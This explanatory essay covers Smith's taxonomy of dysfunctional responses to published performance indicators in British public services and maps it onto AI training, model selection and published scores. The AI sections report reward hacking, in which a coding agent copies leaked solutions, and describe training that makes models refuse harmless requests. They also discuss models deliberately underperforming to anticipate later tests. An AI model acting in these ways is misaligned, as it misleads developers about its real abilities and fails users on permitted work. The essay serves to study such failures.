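# Smith's taxonomy of dysfunctional responses to published performance indicators, and its counterparts in AI training

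## What are performance indicators, and how do they steer an organisation?

A performance indicator is a number used to judge how well an organisation is doing something that matters, such as the share of patients who wait less than 18 weeks for hospital treatment, or the share of pupils who pass an examination. Governments publish these numbers, and reward or penalise hospitals and schools for them, because they expect this to improve services. Services often do improve, but managers who know that their budget or job depends on a number also respond in ways that nobody wanted. Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York, catalogued eight such responses in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), using examples from British public services. His catalogue may now be useful in AI development too, because developers also steer AI systems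 by scores, including scores for honesty and for following instructions.

### One waiting list, many numbers

Hospital waiting times in England show how the parts work together. When a family doctor refers a patient for a knee replacement, for example, a clock starts and runs until treatment begins. Each month, hospitals and other providers count the clocks still running and send their totals to NHS England, which oversees the health service. The official standard, given in NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, is that more than 92% of patients on the list should have been waiting no more than 18 weeks. At the end of June 2026 the share was 65.8% of 7.3 million waits, including estimates for hospitals that sent no data, according to NHS England's *Jun26 RTT statistical press notice* (2026).

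That share is only one way to measure a waiting list. On 12 November 2026, NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* announced that almost 66% of waits were under 18 weeks in September, the best figure since September 2021. The insurance magazine COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) used the same data to report that the list had grown to 7.38 million. Both reports have the direction right. A year earlier, BBC's *NHS waiting list down after three months of rises* had reported 7.39 million waits, with 61.8% of patients under 18 weeks. So the list was about as long as a year before, but roughly 300,000 fewer waits had passed 18 weeks.

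The percentage can also change for reasons that have little to do with care. Suppose 65 of 100 patients have waited less than 18 weeks and ten new patients join the list. The share rises from 65% to 68% (75 of 110), although no hospital has treated anybody sooner.

Other measures of the same waiting list give different impressions. LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* reported 7.37 million treatments outstanding at the end of August 2026 but only 6.24 million patients, since one person can be waiting for several treatments. Of those patients, 113,339 had waited more than a year. The King's Fund, a health think tank, also gives the median wait, which was 13.3 weeks when 62% of patients had waited less than 18 weeks. A manager who wants to lower the median will prioritise different patients from one who wants to eliminate year-long waits. Goddard, Mannion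 and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, made this point about the indicators of the time, which focused on exceptionally long waits. They observed that the government did not have to choose that aspect of waiting, and that the choice could greatly affect how hospitals behaved.

A target is a value that an indicator should reach, usually by some date. It is set by the controller, which here means whoever chooses the indicators and acts on them, such as a ministry, a regulator or an AI developer. The King's Fund notes that hospitals last met the 92% standard in September 2015. The interim target was 65% by March 2026, and the government has promised a return to 92% by 2029.

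A league table ranks organisations by an indicator. NHS England's *Consultant-led Referral to Treatment Waiting Times Data 2026-27* includes a file of waiting times for every hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals), so any newspaper can sort the trusts from best to worst. Some schemes use bands instead of ranks. *Performance measurement in the new NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001) describes a plan to give each NHS organisation a traffic light. An organisation would be green if it met all the core national targets and came in the top quarter on a wider framework of measures, yellow if it met all or most of the targets but did not reach the top quarter, and red if it fell short of both. Organisations with good results would get lighter inspection, more autonomy and easier access to a special fund. An indicator regime consists of the indicators and the publication,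 rewards and penalties that go with them.

### Measuring, analysing, acting

Goddard and colleagues describe such a regime as a feedback loop with three stages: measurement, analysis and action. For waiting times, hospitals first record the figures. Someone then interprets them, asking, for instance, whether a long list reflects bad management or a poor and ageing district. Then someone acts. A minister might find extra money or remove a chief executive, or a surgeon might agree to operate on Saturdays. The next month's figures register any effect, and the loop starts again. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) class this as homeostatic control, the principle behind a thermostat. The controller sets a measurable target in advance, monitors performance against it, and attaches consequences to the result.

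The comparison with a thermostat makes the loop look slightly better than it is, because hospital managers, unlike a boiler, read the same figures as the minister and know what will follow from them. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) attributes some of the harm to this habit of borrowing metaphors from control engineering without much thought. Its abstract says the paper concerns people who "operate with the best of intentions", so the harm does not require bad faith.

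How strongly the loop affects behaviour depends on the third stage. Goddard and colleagues argue that people may ignore figures that have no consequences, but that staff whose livelihoods depend on the figures may focus more on the report than on the patient. England moved a long way towards the second extreme after 2001. According to Bevan and Hood, the Department of Health reduced about 50 kinds of targets to a single published star rating for each organisation, and managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater risk of being sacked.

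Analysis tends to be the weak stage. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between dials, which give a reliable reading, and tin-openers, which only show that something needs investigating, and they expect most indicators to be tin-openers. Goddard and Smith give the example of a hospital that keeps its patients longer than comparable hospitals do. This looks like a medical failing, but investigation may show that doctors make their ward rounds too late in the day to arrange transport home, so patients who are fit to leave stay another night. The indicator is useful if it prompts that investigation, but a controller who goes straight from the number to a penalty skips it.

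The loop can still work. Goddard and colleagues had no doubt that publishing waiting times, with heavy political attention, had helped to improve some aspects of waiting. They were less sure about the rest of the service, and they pointed out that the government's own evidence was circular. Ministers had declared the Patient's Charter, a set of published standards for the NHS, a success because patients were waiting less time for admission. But that wait was the Charter's main measure, so the improvement could not show what had happened to anything the Charter did not cover.

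### Why Britain published, and why Smith looked to planned economies

For many years the NHS made little use of performance indicators. It relied instead on what Smith calls "clan" control, in which the centre depends on staff who share its aims rather than on formal measurement. Indicators gradually replaced this arrangement. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005) is the report of a Royal Statistical Society working party on which Smith sat. It dates the systematic use of indicators in British public services to the 1980s and their central importance to the early 1990s, when the Citizen's Charter and its offshoots, including the Patient's Charter, set minimum standards for selected services.

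The working party gives several reasons. Computers had made it cheap to record what public services did. The public wanted professionals and institutions to answer for their work. Governments were making more use of explicit contracts, which have to refer to something countable. They were also under pressure to show that they spent money efficiently. *The public sector performance paradox* (2021), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), connects the growing attention to performance with the "new public management" reforms of the 1980s, which aimed at budget savings and efficiency. In Britain, the change of government in 1997 strengthened the trend. The Conservatives had made hospitals compete in an internal market, but Goddard and colleagues explain that Labour gave performance information the central role instead.

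Bird and colleagues distinguish three uses of performance indicators: finding out which policies work, judging the competence of particular people or institutions, and holding ministers to account for the services they oversee. In practice, the indicators were mostly used to judge providers, the use in which those who supply the figures have the most to lose. Some governments disliked the result. Northern Ireland and Wales abolished school league tables, and New South Wales and the Republic of Ireland legislated against them.

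Smith suggests the centrally planned economy as a precedent worth studying, and it resembles British public services fairly closely. A shop that serves people badly loses customers, and its owner sees takings fall. Soviet factories faced little of that pressure, and neither did British hospitals or schools whose users could not easily go elsewhere. In both cases a ministry had to rely on reports to learn how the work was going, and had to supply the pressure itself. The Soviet Union ran on production targets for some 60 years, so economists had a long record of how managers respond to them. Bevan and Hood credit the system with industrialising a backward economy, but they also describe chronic manipulation by managers and persistent neglect of quality. They find it ironic that Western governments adopted the same basic approach just as the Soviet version was collapsing. One difference in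 the British version was the large part played by semi-independent inspectors and auditors, although Bevan and Hood doubt that most of them were independent enough to add much credibility.

### The controller sees only signs

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants a result, and the agent does the work. The principal sees only some signs of the result and rewards those. For example, a health minister wants sick people to get treatment promptly and in order of need, but she sees only a percentage. The hospital's staff know which patients are in pain, which operations they have put off and how they arrived at the figure. If the minister could see all this, she could reward good care directly, and if staff cared about exactly what she cares about, they could disregard a badly chosen reward. The problem arises only when the agent knows more than the principal and what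 benefits the agent differs somewhat from what the principal wants.

Bevan and Hood describe four situations that could lie behind a hospital's report that it has met its targets. All may be well. The hospital may have met the targets by neglecting unmeasured work. It may have produced the right number through actions that defeat the purpose of the target. Or it may have missed the target and falsified the data. A controller reading the report cannot tell these cases apart unless she already knows how many of the people she deals with would do such things.

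The minister may also have reasons not to look closely. Bird and colleagues stress that a government uses the same figures to monitor public services and to answer to the public. A minister is both the hospital's principal and the voters' agent, and she welcomes a good number in both roles.

Warnings about performance measures are older than the British reforms. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published an article on the harm that such measures do inside organisations. One of its cases, as summarised by the accounting professor Martin, concerns employment interviewers whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers rushed through interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more weight a social statistic carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort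 the activity it is supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British attempts to control inflation through the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control. Smith added to these general warnings by distinguishing the different things that can go wrong.

### Rewards and scores in AI

AI developers are controllers too. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, first learns to predict text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers later train it on a reward, a number that some procedure gives to each answer the model produces to a prompt. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce the kind of answer that scores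 well, which its developers hope is also the kind they want.

Sometimes a simple rule can supply the reward: a piece of code passes its tests or fails them. There is no such rule for tact or candour. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. In a common design the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

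$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Once the model predicts the comparisons well enough, the developer uses its scores in place of human judges, who couldn't read every answer that training generates. The scores are two steps removed from the goal of good answers, because they estimate what people prefer in a quick comparison, and that preference is itself a sign of a good answer.

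Developers also use scores for selection, without training on them. They may train ten versions of a model, test all ten and release the one that scores highest. Selection changes no parameters, but it still favours whatever raises the score, including luck. Many of the tests are alignment metrics, which measure whether a system behaves as its developers intend. In a typical one, a human or automatic grader marks the answers to a few hundred prompts as honest or dishonest, or as faithful or unfaithful to the instructions, and the metric is the percentage that pass.

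One such number is never enough, because a model that refuses every request will do perfectly on a test of avoiding harm and still be useless. Developers therefore combine several metrics, which raises a problem Ridgway had already described. In Martin's summary, someone given several separate measures must judge when a gain on one justifies a loss on another, while a composite measure determines this with explicit weights. If helpfulness counts for 0.7 of a combined reward and harmlessness for 0.3, a change that adds ten points to helpfulness and takes twenty from harmlessness raises the total by one point, and training will favour it whether or not anyone would have approved the trade.

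Developers also face the circularity that Goddard and colleagues found in the case for the Patient's Charter, since a model's high score on the measure used to train it is weak evidence of anything else. They usually address this with a held-out measure, which they use to check the result but not for training or selection. A measure can easily stop being held out. A developer who discards three versions of a model because they did badly on the held-out test has begun to select by it, and needs a new test.

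## Which responses did Smith list, and on what evidence?

Smith's list of harmful responses changed in length over several years. In his 1993 study of NHS maternity services, *Outcome-related performance indicators and organisational control in the public sector*, Smith identified seven possible consequences of publishing a single measure. By 1995 he had eight. In 1998 Goddard and colleagues interviewed staff at eight hospital trusts and reported what they heard under five of the 1995 headings. In 2001 Goddard and Smith gave NHS managers a list of nine. Here are the versions side by side, with a one-line definition of each pattern.

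| Pattern | Meaning | 1993 (seven) | 1995 (eight) | 1998 (five headings) | 2001 (nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Concentrating on what the indicators cover and neglecting important work they leave out | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suboptimization | Pursuing one's own unit's targets at the expense of the whole organisation or service | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Myopia | Concentrating on short-term results at the expense of effects that show up years later | yes | yes | yes | yes |
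| Measure fixation | Pursuing success as measured instead of the result behind the measure | not named | yes | no | yes |
| Misrepresentation | Manipulating reported data, by anything from favourable classification to fraud, so that the report differs from what happened | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misinterpretation | Drawing wrong conclusions from figures that may be accurate | not named | yes | no | yes |
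| Gaming | Changing behaviour for strategic advantage, typically by holding back now to get easier targets later | not named | yes | yes | yes |
| Ossification | Paralysis or loss of innovation under a rigid set of measures | not named | yes | no | yes |
| Complacency | Losing the ambition to improve because one's results compare adequately with other people's | not named | no | no | yes |
| Convergence | Staying near the average so as not to stand out, instead of trying to excel | probably | no | no | no |

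The 1993 column is less certain than the others. Goddard and colleagues, who include Smith, describe four findings of the maternity study that correspond to tunnel vision, suboptimization, myopia and misrepresentation. They do not name the other three consequences.

The source of the term "convergence" is also hard to identify. It is not among the eight consequences listed in 1995, and Goddard and Smith do not use the word. The 1993 study is therefore the probable source, but this is an inference. The definition in the table gives the term's general meaning, not Smith's wording.

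The behaviour does appear in 2001, under complacency, where Goddard and Smith mention managers who knew they could probably do better but were happy to sit in the middle of the range, where nobody would notice them. This doesn't fit the definition very well, because a complacent manager thinks average results are good enough, whereas these managers knew theirs were not and had a reason for keeping them there. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy, in *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, describe a variant in which providers distort their figures to show moderately good performance, but not too good. Only the reported figures have to stay near the middle, whatever the actual performance.

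### Five causes

Smith also sorted his eight consequences from 1995 by cause, starting from the principal-agent problem. He traced tunnel vision, suboptimization, myopia, measure fixation and misrepresentation to three causes: the agent's goals do not match the principal's, the measurement scheme diverges from the organisation's objectives, or nobody can measure what matters. He attributed misinterpretation and gaming to the controller's inability to handle performance data, and ossification to an inability to respond to new circumstances.

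One of Smith's examples shows how goals can conflict even within a single organisation. Managers of local benefit offices in the British social security system resisted a plan to introduce new information technology, because retraining their staff would have made it harder to meet their targets for settling claims quickly. The wider project suffered as a result.

Smith traces gaming, in which a manager deliberately holds back, to the controller rather than the manager. A controller often has no benchmark for an organisation except its past results, so she bases next year's target on this year's figure. A manager who does well this year therefore gets a harder target. If the controller could work out independently how much a hospital was able to do, the manager would gain very little by holding back.

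Smith thought that many of these problems came from a naive model of production, in which a unit turns inputs into well-defined outputs and an indicator is simply the ratio of one to the other. That model might be adequate for a brickworks, but in public services the outputs are often hard to identify and measure. Several organisations may produce them jointly, which encourages suboptimization, and they may develop over many years, which encourages myopia.

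Goddard and colleagues later grouped the same responses by stage of the feedback loop (measurement, analysis or action). Most fall under measurement. Faulty inference falls under analysis, and gaming falls under action because it depends on how the controller uses the results. Misrepresentation comes up twice, because staff supply the data and so can misreport it, and because they have a reason to do so once their livelihoods depend on the data.

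This arrangement helps a controller predict when problems will occur, but the 1995 grouping is more useful for working out who is responsible. Only some of the eight consequences require staff to want something the controller does not. Misinterpretation, for example, can occur even when everyone in a service is honest and fully committed to its aims.

### Maternity units and the perinatal mortality rate

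The 1993 study concerned the perinatal mortality rate, which is the number of stillbirths and deaths in the first week of life divided by the total number of births, and was already a well-established measure of maternity care. Smith first worked out which distortions to expect from earlier writing on management control and the Soviet economy. He then did a case study of the maternity services to see whether publishing the rate had produced them.

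Goddard and colleagues reported that managers were concentrating on perinatal mortality at the expense of other aspects of their performance. They also reported that maternity units were paying less attention than before to long-term outcomes and to the effects of their actions on other parts of the health service. There was also some suggestion that doctors had let the definition of the perinatal mortality rate influence how they reported the timing of deaths.

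That last possibility arises because the definition excluded the first 28 weeks of pregnancy. Suppose a unit has 4,000 births in a year and 32 perinatal deaths, a rate of 8 per thousand. If doctors date two of the stillbirths to just before 28 weeks, 30 deaths remain among 3,998 births, and the rate falls to 7.5. The doctors have not made up any figures, and in a doubtful case the earlier date may be an honest judgement. This is probably why the finding was only a suggestion, while the other three were firmer.

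How much the study found overall is a little unclear. In the abstract, Smith claims to have found "many of the expected distortions", but five years later he and his colleagues wrote of compelling evidence for some of the seven. The four findings above fit either description.

The study is more interesting than its size suggests because the distortions appeared even though the indicator was the death of babies, which is clearly valuable to reduce. However, Smith was looking for effects he had predicted, which makes it easier to see them in ambiguous behaviour. A case study of one indicator in one service also cannot easily separate the effect of publication from other pressures on maternity managers at the time. Smith did not want the NHS to abandon performance audit, but he thought much would depend on the incentives in a scheme and the style in which managers applied it.

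### Eight hospital trusts, 41 interviews

The Department of Health funded the broader 1998 study mainly to find out what information people used to judge hospital trusts, including informal information such as reputation. Unintended consequences were a secondary topic. Goddard and colleagues asked senior staff in each of two NHS regional offices to nominate four hospitals with a wide range of performance. They restricted the choice to district general hospitals so that the eight would be fairly similar in other ways.

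At each trust they interviewed the chief executive, the medical director, a nurse manager and a junior doctor. One junior doctor did not turn up, which left 31 interviews. They also interviewed the finance director of the local health authority that bought each trust's services, sometimes with colleagues present, and staff at the two regional offices, bringing the total to 41.

The evidence was clearest for tunnel vision. Staff at all levels said that the indicators drew attention away from equally legitimate work, and they most often blamed the waiting-time targets. A senior employee at one health authority spent most of the working week chasing the trust about individual patients whose waits were about to breach the standard. Another tactic was to shorten the list cheaply by treating all the cataract patients and leaving people who needed more expensive operations waiting.

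One finance director doubted that more indicators would help, because he thought there were too many already. He argued that nobody could do well on all of them, so people would waste time trying to discover which one really counted.

The evidence of gaming was also good, and most of it concerned the efficiency index, a yearly measure of how much activity the NHS got for its money. Respondents were reluctant to make large gains in one year in case their superiors expected the same again. One trust had started near the top of the table and saw little room to improve. It decided to let its performance slip in some areas so that it could get credit for improving later.

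Some interviewees described tricks that they or others had used to misrepresent data, while others were confident that nothing of the kind happened in their organisation. One trick was to count a patient twice when a second consultant in the same hospital took over. Another was to leave out clinics that had run late because the consultant was ill. Most of those involved regarded this as "massaging" the data, not misrepresenting it. One health authority finance director admitted colluding with the local trust over its efficiency figures, and found that the false figures had to be kept consistent from year to year, so they moved further and further from reality.

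Distortion was not always meant to make a trust look better. Extra money tended to go to trusts that missed their waiting targets, and some chief executives said it was fairly easy to make a waiting list look longer to claim a share. A medical director suggested making up the figures on patients' complaints because the official return classified complaints differently from his trust, and he saw no point in five hours of extra work.

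The evidence for the remaining two headings is weaker. Many respondents complained that the indicators were short term, and one chief executive who had inherited a mess said of his predecessor's departure, "Timing is all". But most respondents were fairly optimistic about myopia. Regional staff were willing to tolerate a bad financial year if a trust had a sensible long-term plan.

The junior doctors were a weak example of suboptimization. They had their own goals, chiefly a good reference for the next job, but many of them knew almost nothing about the indicators, so the indicators can hardly have caused the mismatch with the organization's goals. A better example was "bed blocking", where patients stayed in hospital because health and social services could not agree who was responsible for them.

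These interviews show that experienced people recognised the behaviours and could give particulars, but they are weak evidence of how widespread the behaviours were. Regional managers chose the hospitals, and Goddard and colleagues give examples under each heading without saying in how many of the 41 interviews each behaviour came up. Some of the more damaging stories were about somebody else, such as a predecessor or a neighbouring trust. The five headings also came from a list that one of the authors had written, and sorting evidence under existing headings is unlikely to reveal that the headings are wrong.

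A survey of schools provides a partial check from outside the York group. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) reports that Carol Fitz-Gibbon applied Smith's list to questionnaires from 104 head teachers of British primary schools. In answers to open-ended questions, the heads raised all eight consequences except ossification. These answers carry some weight because the heads used their own words. But a consequence would count as mentioned even if only a few heads raised it, and a head who comments on a danger has not necessarily seen it happen.

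### Where does the "hello nurse" belong?

Actual cases can be hard to assign to a single category. In the 1990s accident and emergency departments had a target of dealing with each new patient within five minutes. Some hospitals met it with a "hello nurse", who made contact with patients as they came in and did little else. In 1998 Goddard and colleagues classed this as tunnel vision. By 2001 Goddard and Smith, two of the same three authors, had reclassified it as measure fixation.

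The 1998 paper had no heading for measure fixation, so the example of the nurse had to go under another heading. It can reasonably be classed as either tunnel vision or measure fixation. Tunnel vision is the neglect of unmeasured work, and a nurse who stands at the door cannot do unmeasured work elsewhere in the department. Her greeting is also measure fixation because it meets the target without getting patients treated any sooner. It is not misrepresentation, as long as the hospital accurately records what she did and when.

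The controller's choice of description matters because each suggests a different repair. Adding an indicator for the neglected work might bring the nurse back to it from the door, but an empty greeting would still meet the target. To fix that, the controller would have to redefine the target, perhaps as the time until a clinician assesses the patient.

Other cases from the trusts also fit Smith's categories awkwardly. Some hospitals put people on a "pending list", a waiting list for the waiting list. Goddard and colleagues mention this under tunnel vision, although the problem is that the official figure no longer shows how many people are waiting. Under misrepresentation, they describe a casualty consultant who wanted to admit patients the hospital would otherwise have sent home, because each admission would add to its activity figures. The medical director refused, on the grounds that this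 was bad medicine and that somebody would find out. If he had agreed, the admissions would have been real and the figures accurate, which by Smith's own definitions is measure fixation rather than misrepresentation.

Writers outside York have classified the responses in still other ways. Van Thiel and Leeuw illustrate measure fixation with American teachers who helped their pupils cheat in tests and built lessons around what they expected the tests to contain. The cheating would count as misrepresentation, because it makes the reported result false, and a curriculum confined to the test is a standard case of tunnel vision.

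The term "gaming" causes the most confusion because its ordinary meaning is much wider than Smith's. In Smith's sense, a manager who games the system holds back and accepts looking worse this year. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) defines gaming as manipulating behaviour in order to look better, for example by choosing easier patients. Two researchers could therefore report gaming at the same hospital after seeing opposite behaviour. Li and Evans do recognise the problem Smith had in mind, and give the example of an organisation that saves money and gets a smaller budget the following year as a result. However, they classify it as "insensitivity", where an assessment punishes or rewards the wrong people.

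Goddard and Smith concede that their categories may overlap and interact, and it seems right to use them that way. The names refer to different mechanisms, and a single act can involve several, so nobody can simply count cases by category and add up the results.

### Rival catalogues

Before Smith, Bouckaert and Balk described 13 "diseases" of public productivity measurement in 1991. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, Bouckaert and Balk traced these to wrong assumptions, measurement errors, and problems with the content, position and number of measures. One is the Pangloss disease, the belief that government must already be efficient because somebody would otherwise have changed it. In the example given for another, the Mandelbrot disease, northern Britain appears to have more fires than other parts of Europe because it has a better method of counting them.

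Smith would have called the fires a case of misinterpretation. His list has no counterpart to the Pangloss disease, because that is a reason for not measuring and he was concerned with schemes already in operation. Bouckaert and Balk generally classify faults in the measurement, while Smith classifies people's responses to it, such as tunnel vision, which even a perfectly accurate indicator could produce.

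The catalogue by Mannion and Braithwaite is closer to Smith's, as one would expect, since Russell Mannion also worked on the 1998 trusts study. It contains 20 dysfunctional consequences of performance measurement in the NHS. Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, set them out in four groups:

- **Poor measurement:** tunnel vision, myopia, ossification and measurement fixation, together with anachronism (data that arrive too late to help) and quantification privileging (favouring what one can count).
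- **Badly aimed rewards and penalties:** insensitivity, complacency, silo-creation, greater inequality, and over- or undercompensation (paying too much or too little for good results).
- **Breach of trust:** gaming, misinterpretation and misrepresentation, along with bullying, lower morale among staff and a general loss of trust.
- **Politicisation:** grandstanding by politicians, and the use of figures to distract the public.

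This list includes eight of the nine patterns from 2001, and silo-creation largely covers the missing one, suboptimization. Smith's list is mostly about how organisations respond to being measured. Several of the additions widen the subject to include effects on staff (bullying and low morale) and politicians' use of the figures (grandstanding).

The grouping is less convincing than Smith's in at least one respect. It counts misinterpretation as a breach of trust, but a minister who honestly misreads a table of death rates has not broken anyone's trust. Smith's explanation, that controllers have trouble handling the data, fits this case better.

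Rotondo and colleagues looked for all 20 consequences in the Italian health service. They interviewed a national official, four senior regional executives and eight directors of healthcare organisations, and held focus groups with 120 health professionals. They report evidence for every consequence except the use of figures as a political diversion, and add three new ones: measurement overload, misconsideration and exploitation. However, they describe overcompensation in Italy as "virtually non-existent" because there are so few financial incentives, so they evidently counted a consequence as supported without finding it.

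Li and Evans compiled the longest catalogue, drawing 48 consequences from 41 papers on health care and interviews in Ontario. Some of these are benefits. The list includes both reduced morale and improved morale, the latter among people who take pride in good results. Because the catalogue records only possible consequences, readers can't tell from it which of the two is more common.

### How common, and how harmful?

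Li and Evans provide the best evidence that the literature is a poor guide to which problems are most prominent in practice. In the papers they reviewed, the most common negative consequences were measure fixation, tunnel vision, and misrepresentation or gaming, all of which are on Smith's list. They then analysed interviews with 147 people who ran, or worked under, the system for managing cancer and kidney care in Ontario. These people talked most about four problems that are not among Smith's headings: administrative burden, insensitivity, reduced morale and what Li and Evans call systemic dysfunction, meaning priorities and indicators that contradict each other across programmes.

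One possible explanation is that Ontario differs from England, where much of the literature comes from. People may also be more willing to complain to an interviewer about paperwork than to admit to manipulation, especially when the interviewer works for the agency in charge, as was the case here. Researchers may also tend to find patterns that earlier lists have already named. The interviews don't show how often anything happened, because they rest on a single question that invited people to describe negative consequences. Nor does the literature review, because Li and Evans set out to build a typology and did not assess the quality of the evidence behind each entry.

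To estimate how often each behaviour occurs, a study would need a sample of organisations that were not chosen for being interesting, clear definitions of each behaviour, and a way to detect it that did not rely on people admitting to it. Neither York study met these requirements. Overlap between the categories makes estimation harder still. Li and Evans found that the consequences often reinforce one another, so a researcher who found low morale and misreported data in the same hospital might not know whether to count one problem or two.

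A scheme can produce every behaviour on the list and still do more good than harm. Ontario's cancer system is a possible example. Li and Evans cite an earlier finding that 89% of the indicators its agency prioritised over 15 years showed sustained improvement. That evidence is as circular as the case for the Patient's Charter was, but the list of complaints does not prove net harm either. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy think it is essentially impossible to separate the effects of targets from those of everything else in a system as large as the NHS.

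A list of dysfunctional responses is more useful before a scheme starts, when its designers can ask how each one might arise. They do not always do this. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy quote Bird and colleagues' complaint that practitioners anticipate many perverse outcomes that designers then ignore when designing the indicators.

In 1995 Smith made the bolder prediction that most indicator schemes would fail unless their designers gave serious thought to the problems he had described, though he did not oppose publishing indicators. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy repeat the prediction without the condition, which makes him sound more hostile to indicators than he was. Even with the condition, the prediction is a claim about how often schemes fail. His examples give good reasons to expect trouble, but they come from schemes where trouble had already appeared, and he had no count of the schemes where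 it had not.

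## When is an AI system in the position of the measured organisation?

Smith's list describes how people respond when they know they will be judged by a number. A model in training usually does not know this, and a finished model does not respond to its test score at all. Whether one of Smith's patterns can arise in AI therefore depends on who or what responds to the score, and that differs between training, selection and publication.

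### Training, selection and publication

In training, the score changes the model. Suppose a coding model works honestly in 999 of 1,000 attempts, and in the other copies the solution from a file that its developers forgot to delete. If copying earns a higher reward, each round of training raises the odds of copying. If the odds grow by 10% per round, copying will be as common as honest work after about 73 rounds. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes something similar in an early run. The model used leaked solutions in 12.33% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

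Training on an imperfect reward can also introduce faults that the model did not have before. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes new failures in models that handle images and text, such as refusing harmless requests.

Selecting one model from several does not change any of them. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model for honesty. Their true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of another 3. On average, the top-scoring version will have a measured score of about 86.5 and a true score of about 83.3. This is better than choosing at random, but half of the winner's measured lead over the average is luck. Random error tends to have raised the winner's score, although no version did anything to cause this.

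The errors can be systematic. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of colleges that admit students by their high-school grades. Grades predict success at college, but students who take easier classes get higher grades. The colleges may therefore end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no student has changed their behaviour because of the policy.

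When a developer or research team publishes scores, outsiders judge it by them. This is the situation Smith described, because the people involved know which numbers count and have money and careers at stake. Braganza (2018) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that any competition meant to serve an abstract goal must rely on imperfect measures, and that competitors then aim at the measures. His examples include patient volumes as a measure of hospital performance and the Journal Impact Factor as a measure of scientific value.

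A developer can also assign AI agents to raise a score. Such an agent reads the score in its instructions or in the test output and can act on it, even if nobody has trained it on that score. Its position is closer to a research team's than to that of the model under test.

The same company is often involved in all three cases. It may train a model on one honesty test, use another to choose between versions, and announce the result of a third. It is then the controller in relation to its models and the measured organisation in relation to its customers.

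### What each pattern requires

The table lists the main condition for each pattern and whether each case can meet it. It shows which patterns could occur, but not how often they do.

| Pattern | What it requires | Training | Selection | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Important work that no indicator covers | Yes | Yes, if candidates that do well on the measured work tend to do worse on the rest | Yes |
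| Suboptimization | Units with separate targets that affect a common result | Only if developers score parts of a system separately | Only if developers choose the parts separately | Yes |
| Myopia | Effects that appear after the measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure fixation | A way to raise the score without the result | Yes | Yes, if a candidate already has one | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Control over the report | Only if the model writes the report or can alter the records | Only if a candidate already misreports | Yes |
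| Misinterpretation | A controller who has to draw conclusions from the figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming (Smith's sense) | Foresight that a good result now will bring a harder target later | Only if the model can anticipate later training or tests | Only if a candidate already holds back | Yes |
| Convergence | Comparison with peers, and a cost to standing out | Only if the reward penalises unusual results | Only if the developer rejects unusual candidates | Yes |
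| Ossification | A measure that stays fixed for a long time | Yes, while the reward stays the same | Yes, if one test decides between successive generations | Yes |

Complacency needs a comparison with peers too, but also somebody who is satisfied by it.

Tunnel vision, myopia and measure fixation are the easiest patterns to produce without people, because they require only a gap between the score and the result. Selection can widen this gap when two good qualities trade off. Manheim notes that height and coordination both help in basketball, but taller people tend to be less coordinated. A coach who picks players by height alone will therefore get a clumsier team than one who picks at random, though not necessarily a worse one.

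Gaming is much harder to produce. A model that performs below its ability earns less reward, so ordinary training discourages it from doing so again. Gaming can arise only if the model's behaviour depends in some way on what its developers will do with the score. Convergence has a similar obstacle, because although some training methods compare a model's answers with one another, they favour answers that beat the average over safe, mediocre ones.

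Ossification depends largely on how often the controller changes the measure. The *Maco-RL* developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from tampering. After a separate problem with a lenient automatic grader, they also stopped any attempt that made an invalid tool call and gave it no reward. If a ministry revised its indicators this quickly, hospitals would have little time to settle into a routine, but the revisions would probably also exhaust them.

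### Four ways for a measure to stop working

Unlike Smith's taxonomy, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies failures by how the connection between a measure and a goal breaks. In its model, a regulator, here called the controller, cannot observe the goal $G(s)$ for each possible state $s$ of a system. She instead observes a proxy $M(s)$ and accepts any state where $M(s)$ reaches a threshold $c$. A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure on the proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

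**Regressional Goodhart** is what happened with the ten versions. The proxy equals the goal plus some error,

$$M = G + \text{error},$$

so choosing a high $M$ also means choosing a high error. No imperfect measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest of the four to deal with. A controller who knows how noisy the test is can discount the winner's score. In Smith's terms, the remaining danger is misinterpretation, where the controller takes the winning score at face value.

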